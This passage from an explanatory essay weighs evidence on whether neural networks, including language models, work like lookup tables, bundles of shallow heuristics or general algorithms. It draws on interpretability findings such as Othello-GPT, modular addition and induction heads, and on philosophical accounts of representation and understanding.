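Sheppard and colleagues tested whether a change to training can prevent fracture. They added a second network, called a unified factored organizer, that learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's activity. They trained the main network both to do its task and to make its activity easy to reconstruct, which rewards regular patterns. Networks that learned to draw the butterfly this way had visibly more regular internal patterns.

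The method also sped up grokking. On division modulo 97, a small transformer with both the organizer and weight decay needed about one-twelfth as many training steps as one with weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the organizer reduced the number of steps more than a hundredfold. These figures exclude the extra work of training the organizer.

This partly answers Kumar and colleagues, who suggested that well-organized networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's. Gradient descent can get closer to that kind of organization if training rewards it. But the results don't refute the claim that ordinary training produces fractured networks, and faster grokking doesn't show that the finished transformer uses a different mechanism. Sheppard and colleagues leave the effects on language models to future work.

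## What the findings imply for whether a network is a lookup table

Someone who calls a neural network a lookup table may mean that it retrieves stored replies, as Block's machine does. A weaker version of the charge is that the network consists of a very large number of shallow rules, which would make its success on new cases little better than retrieval. The opposing view is that it computes by general methods. Different findings bear on each of these claims:

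| Claim | Findings in favour | Findings against |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores its replies | Networks can memorize random labels, and language models recite some passages word for word | Storage is limited, and networks answer cases that researchers kept out of training |
| It is a large set of shallow rules | Narrow rules explain much of the arithmetic and Othello play that researchers have traced | Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons to add numbers, months and hours |
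| It computes by general methods | Small networks add with trigonometry, find shortest distances and extend routes | Language models mix methods, and cruder ones sometimes override better ones |

All three claims can be true of one network if they apply to different tasks.

### Stored replies

Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey gives two reasons why language models are not literally Blockheads. The models can memorize only a limited amount, and they produce text that does not occur in their training data. The storage limit alone is enough to show this. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in small transformers, and at that rate a model with a trillion parameters could store about 450 gigabytes. Block's machine would have to store about 10^1500 conversations, so the conclusion would hold even if the measurement were wrong by a factor of a million.

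Novel text is weaker evidence that a network is not a lookup table, because a program can write new sentences using only lookups. It finds which words followed the last two words in its training text, chooses one and repeats. Beckmann and Queloz describe the view that language models are essentially very large versions of such programs. But such a program can't look back far, because its table would become too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a complete table for predicting a word from the previous two needs an entry for each of 2.5 billion pairs. Looking back over nine words would take about 10^42 entries.

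Success in mathematics is further evidence that language models can produce answers they have not stored. Millière and Buckner report that the models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid step-by-step proofs. If a problem is new, a model cannot have stored its proof in advance. But a correct proof does not show how the model found it. The model might have used general methods of reasoning, or it might have tried many combinations of familiar steps and kept those that passed a check.

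### Why the process matters

The goal of a language model's training doesn't fully describe what the trained model does, so there is still reason to look inside it. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that predicting tokens is all a model does because training rewards it for predicting the next token. That argument also ignores the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

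The opposite shortcut is to infer intelligence from good answers. When a child passes a psychological test, observers usually conclude that the child reasoned about it. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, points out that this conclusion depends on knowing that children's brains resemble adults' brains, so that similar behaviour probably has a similar cause. Nobody has such knowledge about a language model, which has also trained on vast amounts of internet text. Grzankowski therefore criticizes Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who gave GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychology and in 2023 reported "sparks" of general intelligence.

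Such tests can mislead, as they did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answers, which investigators discovered by varying who was present and what they knew. Blockhead would be much harder to expose through its behaviour, so Grzankowski concludes that researchers must examine how a system produces its answers.

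On this account, Blockhead has two defects. It follows a fixed script, and the meanings of the sentences make no difference to what it does. Language models are more flexible, but they could still have the second defect. Grzankowski draws on the philosopher Fred Dretske to explain how meaning could make a difference. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever fruit hangs overhead. If the animal has learned to reach up when in that state because the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit. Training could give states inside a network a similar role.

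Grzankowski applies this standard to two networks, GPT-2 Small and Othello-GPT. GPT-2 Small is a language model with about 117 million parameters. If a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to, the model supplies "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit that finds the names, excludes any that occurs twice and outputs the remaining one. Grzankowski considers this a dumb process because it uses no information about giving or who is likely to receive the milk. Othello-GPT does better because it uses an internal representation of the board to predict moves.

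The verdict on GPT-2 Small conflates whether a process is general with whether it is connected to the meaning of the sentence. The model's circuit works for many pairs of names and computes a reusable intermediate result, namely which name occurs twice. By the four marks of a table-like mechanism, it is closer to an algorithm than to a table. It still fails Grzankowski's standard because it has no connection to the meaning of the sentence. The verdict on Othello-GPT leaves open how the network computes its internal board, because the standard only concerns how the network uses it. A board produced by thousands of crude local rules would pass as easily as one produced by a compact procedure.

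### Representation as the alternative to lookup

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) asks whether language models work partly by processing representations or entirely by memorization and table lookup. The answer depends on what counts as a representation, and Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for something to count as one. A street map illustrates them. The map carries information about the streets, and its owner can use that information. Using it helps the owner get around reliably, even from a new starting point. Finally, the map is part of what causes the owner to turn left or right.

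The argument against lookup is that language models sometimes answer cases they have not seen, which a table cannot do. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no answer for 13 × 12. Yetman cites Othello-GPT's success on games missing from its training data, and an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour names with their numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired names and codes at random.

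The model might have memorized the standard colour codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours, which changed every code but preserved the relations among the colours. The model scored 36%, about the same as before. Yetman argues that lookup cannot explain such results and that representation is the only plausible explanation left.

Elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete, and this list omits rules of thumb. In one of Yetman's own examples, Maha has to collect her children from a school she has never driven to from work. She could use a map, but she could also know that taking every second right turn leads to the school from any starting point. We can't tell from her arrival which method she used. Yetman therefore turns to evidence from inside networks, where the case is much stronger because researchers can read Othello-GPT's internal board and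 change its moves by editing that board.

However, many heuristics also satisfy the four conditions. For example, a group of neurons that responds to results ending in 8 carries information that later layers can use. These neurons help the model answer thousands of different questions, and switching them off makes it worse at them. Finding representations therefore rules out a pure lookup table, but it doesn't show whether the network uses shallow rules or a general algorithm.

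Yetman discusses a related case in which the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by whether the second reused words from the first. This rule works on many ordinary test questions, but it would also accept "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat". Yetman accepts that the rule can support robust behaviour on one set of sentences and not on another, so the verdict depends on which behaviour one wants to explain.

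In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein respond to sceptics who think that language models store many answers and use shallow heuristics to extend them to new prompts. They first reply that memorization counts against representation only if representation requires robust models or humanlike reasoning. If representing something just means carrying information about it, a system that memorizes can still represent the world. They also argue that networks do more than memorize, citing the modular-addition network's move from stored answers to trigonometry and Othello-GPT's success on games left out of its training data.

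These two networks show that a transformer can learn a method that works beyond its training examples, but not that ChatGPT uses one in a given conversation. Both are small and learned a single task, although the paper calls them large language models. The Othello result also rules out only that the network memorized games, since shallow rules can work on new games. Elsewhere in the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein accept that Othello-GPT's behaviour may be "less psychological" if it chooses moves with thousands of one-shot rules. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that language models do not simply use shallow heuristics.

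### Understanding in tiers and fragments

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts connect. They distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things into facts, or keeps track of a changing situation.
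- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that produces them all. Their main example is modular addition.

These tiers do not match the distinction between lookup tables and algorithms. State-of-the-world understanding includes both the link from Michael Jordan to basketball, which is a stored association, and the state of an Othello board, which the network computes for each game. A network could therefore have this kind of understanding and still work largely like a lookup table.

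Only principled understanding requires a general algorithm, and it is debatable whether an algorithm is enough. A pocket calculator's adding circuit also does all its sums with one compact procedure, but few people would say it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network found its method by compressing examples, while engineers built the method into the calculator. That difference may matter for understanding, but it doesn't affect whether the network or the calculator looks up its answers.

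Beckmann and Queloz also stress that better mechanisms do not replace cruder ones. They compare a language model to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. For example, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of arguments correctly. But the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with odd premises, such as "all apples are vegetations", than one with believable premises, because other mechanisms that responded to the content outweighed the logical circuit. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that finding a good circuit in a model does not justify trusting the model the way people trust a mind that relies on a few unifying principles.

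Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system that only memorizes has none, and a system understands more if its internal model is more compact and predicts well under a wider range of conditions. In one demonstration, a network with 697 parameters learned the shape of a curved landscape from 262,144 sample points. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 22,000 bits, or less than a tenth of a bit per point, so the network could not have stored the points separately.

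But the network approximated the landscape's curves with many flat pieces, each accurate in one small area, rather than recovering the short formula behind the landscape. This fits Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often understand something real about their subject, but through locally reliable fragments instead of a small set of reusable principles.

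### The sceptical case

The cleanest algorithms come from small networks that learned one task, usually one with a known compact solution. In several cases, the training also penalized large or unnecessary weights. Language models learn many tasks at once from messy text, and many of those tasks have no compact solution. Researchers find stored facts, narrow rules and shared mechanisms together in these models. Even the shared mechanisms can be unreliable. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same addition mechanism for numbers and months, but it often gets the month wrong.

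Sceptics can accept that language models handle new cases and still deny that they use general methods. Millière and Buckner describe a position on which the models mostly interpolate, doing well on inputs similar to their training examples and poorly on inputs unlike any of them. This view is supported by cases where trivial changes to a problem made a model's performance collapse. Many of these cases involve models from 2023 and 2024. Later models may pass the same tests, but a sceptic can reply that they have just learned more rules.

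The most serious worry is that a large enough bag of rules may have the same defect as a lookup table. Block's machine replies sensibly only where someone has stored a sensible reply, and a bag of rules answers correctly only where training has produced enough rules that fit. Suppose each rule covers 1,000 cases. One could split each rule into ten rules of 100 cases, and keep splitting until every rule covers a single case. The answers would stay the same, but the bag would have become a lookup table. No single split seems to turn real computation into retrieval, so the sceptic concludes that the original bag was never much better than a table.

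### What can be said in reply

The splitting argument shows only that the difference is one of degree, and a difference built up in small steps can still be large. The argument does not account for the thousandfold growth in the number of parts over those steps, or for the system's loss of its ability to handle cases outside its training.

Rules can also be combined to identify results that never occurred in training, which table entries cannot do. Ten rules for the last digit of a result, ten for the tens digit and ten for the hundreds digit are enough to identify any number from 0 to 999. If only 300 of these results occurred in training, 30 rules that had learned their digits properly could still identify the other 700, while a table would have no entries for them. This advantage depends on the task. Rules for the parts of names would help much less in identifying an athlete's sport, because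 those parts carry little information about it.

Whether a network is only interpolating between its training examples depends on how one measures similarity. In the modular-addition network, 50 + 80 and 60 + 70 produce the same internal quantities because they have the same sum. If researchers measure similarity by a network's own activity, almost any correct answer to a new question can count as interpolation. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner suggest that interpolation in such learned spaces may be what makes these networks flexible. To make their claim testable, sceptics would have to decide in advance which new cases count as similar.

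General procedures also occur in networks that were not built for a single task. One example is the induction head, a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If "Michael Jordan" appears early in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely. One attention head records at each token which token came before it. A head in a later layer then finds a token that followed an earlier "Michael" and copies it. The circuit works just as well on random sequences, so it does not depend on stored pairs. Researchers first found it in a two-layer network. Beckmann and Queloz report that it also seems to be important in large models, though the evidence there is mainly behavioural.

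Millière and Buckner adopt the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between computations that are content-specific and those that are not. A content-specific computation depends on particular inputs, like the link from "Curiosity killed the" to "cat". A computation that is not content-specific applies the same procedure whatever the inputs are about, as induction heads do. Wu and colleagues found another mechanism of this kind in a transformer trained on short programs. Given assignments such as a = 5, b = a and c = b, the mechanism traces c back to 5, whichever variables and values the program uses. Earlier in training, the transformer had relied on shallow rules.

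People also rely on memorized sums and rules of thumb, and the content of an argument affects how they judge its logic. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe the conclusion. In the Wason selection task, participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do better when the rule is about underage drinking than when it is about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models.

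This comparison shows that using shortcuts does not disqualify a system from reasoning, but language models may still lack other abilities that people have. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice when a shortcut is failing, override it and look for a simpler principle. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may gain some of this ability. But the written steps are an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner report evidence that whether the steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct.

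A single model can also work like a lookup table on some tasks and not on others. A language model may recall an athlete's sport from stored associations, continue a repeated name with a general copying procedure, and do arithmetic with a method between those two. It can also combine methods in a single answer. When Llama-3.1-8B counts months, it adds with a shared mechanism and may then convert the sum to a month with a small table. Asking how a model does a particular task is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole model is a lookup table.

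### Can "it is all heuristics" be wrong?

Some people accept that networks are bags of heuristics but do not consider this a criticism. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, an online essay, proposes that heuristics are a useful model of everything a neural network computes. It argues that networks succeed on new cases by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. It suggests more tentatively that learning and combining enough heuristics could lead to human-level AI and beyond. The essay defines a heuristic as any simple, local and understandable function, such as a logical operation, an arithmetic step or a lookup. Later heuristics can use the results of earlier ones, and explaining one run of a model might take between a thousand and a million of them.

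The author admits that some versions of this hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited. A neuron in the modular-addition network that adds two waves and applies ReLU fits the definition of a heuristic because it is a simple local function, and so does each step of schoolbook addition. If general algorithms also count as bags of heuristics, no network could disprove the hypothesis, but it would no longer support the sceptic.

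The hypothesis that networks contain only heuristics is easier to test if it means that the rules' effects add up, with no procedure organizing them. Removing a rule should then mainly affect the cases it covers, and a larger range of cases should require more rules. The first prediction fits Llama3-8B's arithmetic reasonably well. It does not fit the modular-addition network, where removing the few key frequencies reduces performance to chance across the whole task, so the hypothesis in this narrower sense does not hold for every network.

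The author thinks the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics is more falsifiable. The athlete-recall study is a possible counterexample, because the Google DeepMind team could not find an understandable set of rules for the lookup. A defender could still say that researchers have not looked hard enough, so researchers could agree on a standard in advance. For example, the standard could require a list of at most 1,000 rules, each short enough to state in a sentence, to predict a network's answers on new inputs with a given accuracy.

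The essay also warns of a streetlight effect. Simple heuristics are easier to find than complex data structures, so researchers will find more of them even if both are common. A similar bias can favour general algorithms, because researchers often choose tasks with compact solutions that they know how to recognize. The number of published examples of each kind is therefore a poor guide to how common that kind is in large models.

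### Can a network of fixed size implement an algorithm?

Circuit theory suggests a more basic objection, that perhaps no network really implements an algorithm. An algorithm such as long addition has one finite description and works for numbers of any length, whereas a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. In practice, so does a transformer, which has a fixed vocabulary, a maximum input length and limited numerical precision. It can therefore compute only a finite function, and as Yetman notes, a lookup table can compute any finite function.

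Computer scientists compare circuits with algorithms by considering a family of circuits, one for each input length. Such a family can compute functions that no algorithm can. Suppose someone numbers all computer programs, and the circuit for inputs of length *n* outputs 1 if program *n* eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every program, but each circuit needs to store only one bit, the answer for its own program. The family therefore exists, even though no program can generate all its circuits.

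A family of circuits is called uniform if a program can generate every circuit in it, and only uniform families correspond to algorithms. Hence the problem is called the uniformity objection. The same circuit can belong to both a uniform family and a non-uniform one, so one circuit is not enough to determine which answers a larger version would give.

No network of fixed size can add numbers of unlimited length, but neither can any physical computer. A standard circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers uses five logic gates for each binary digit, or 320 in all. A table for the same sums needs 2^128 entries, about 3 × 10^38. The circuit and the table compute the same finite function in very different ways. In the circuit, engineers can find the wire that carries a 1 from one column to the next, cut it and predict which sums will go wrong. The four marks of a table-like mechanism can be checked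 for in a single circuit, whatever family it belongs to.

A network's size is also evidence of whether it is a lookup table. In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that almost every function of *n* yes-or-no inputs needs a circuit with roughly 2^*n*/*n* gates. Only unusually structured functions have much smaller circuits. A small network that gives the right answers across a very large domain must therefore be using some structure in the task, even if nobody has identified it.

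McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained on very different moduli follow the same template. This suggests a common rule behind the whole family of networks, although each modulus still needed its own training. In the shortest-path network, the same weights also worked on maps much larger than those it was trained on. This is much closer to an ordinary algorithm, in which one finite description covers inputs of many sizes.

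A language model can also extend its computation by writing down intermediate steps. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use the text it has already written as memory. Millière and Buckner note that this lets models solve step-by-step problems they could not solve in a single pass. The length of the text is still limited, just as a computer's memory is.

Yetman makes a different distinction, in which a language model is either a finite-state machine without representations or something more powerful that has them. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and changes from one to another as it reads its input. But even a very simple one can do more than recall stored answers, because it can carry out a general algorithm by applying a small lookup table repeatedly. Consider a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", that starts in "even" and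 switches whenever it reads a 1. Its rules fit in a table with four entries, one for each combination of state and input digit. Its state is a reusable intermediate quantity that records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The machine therefore correctly determines whether the number of 1s is odd in a string of any length, including strings that nobody has written down.
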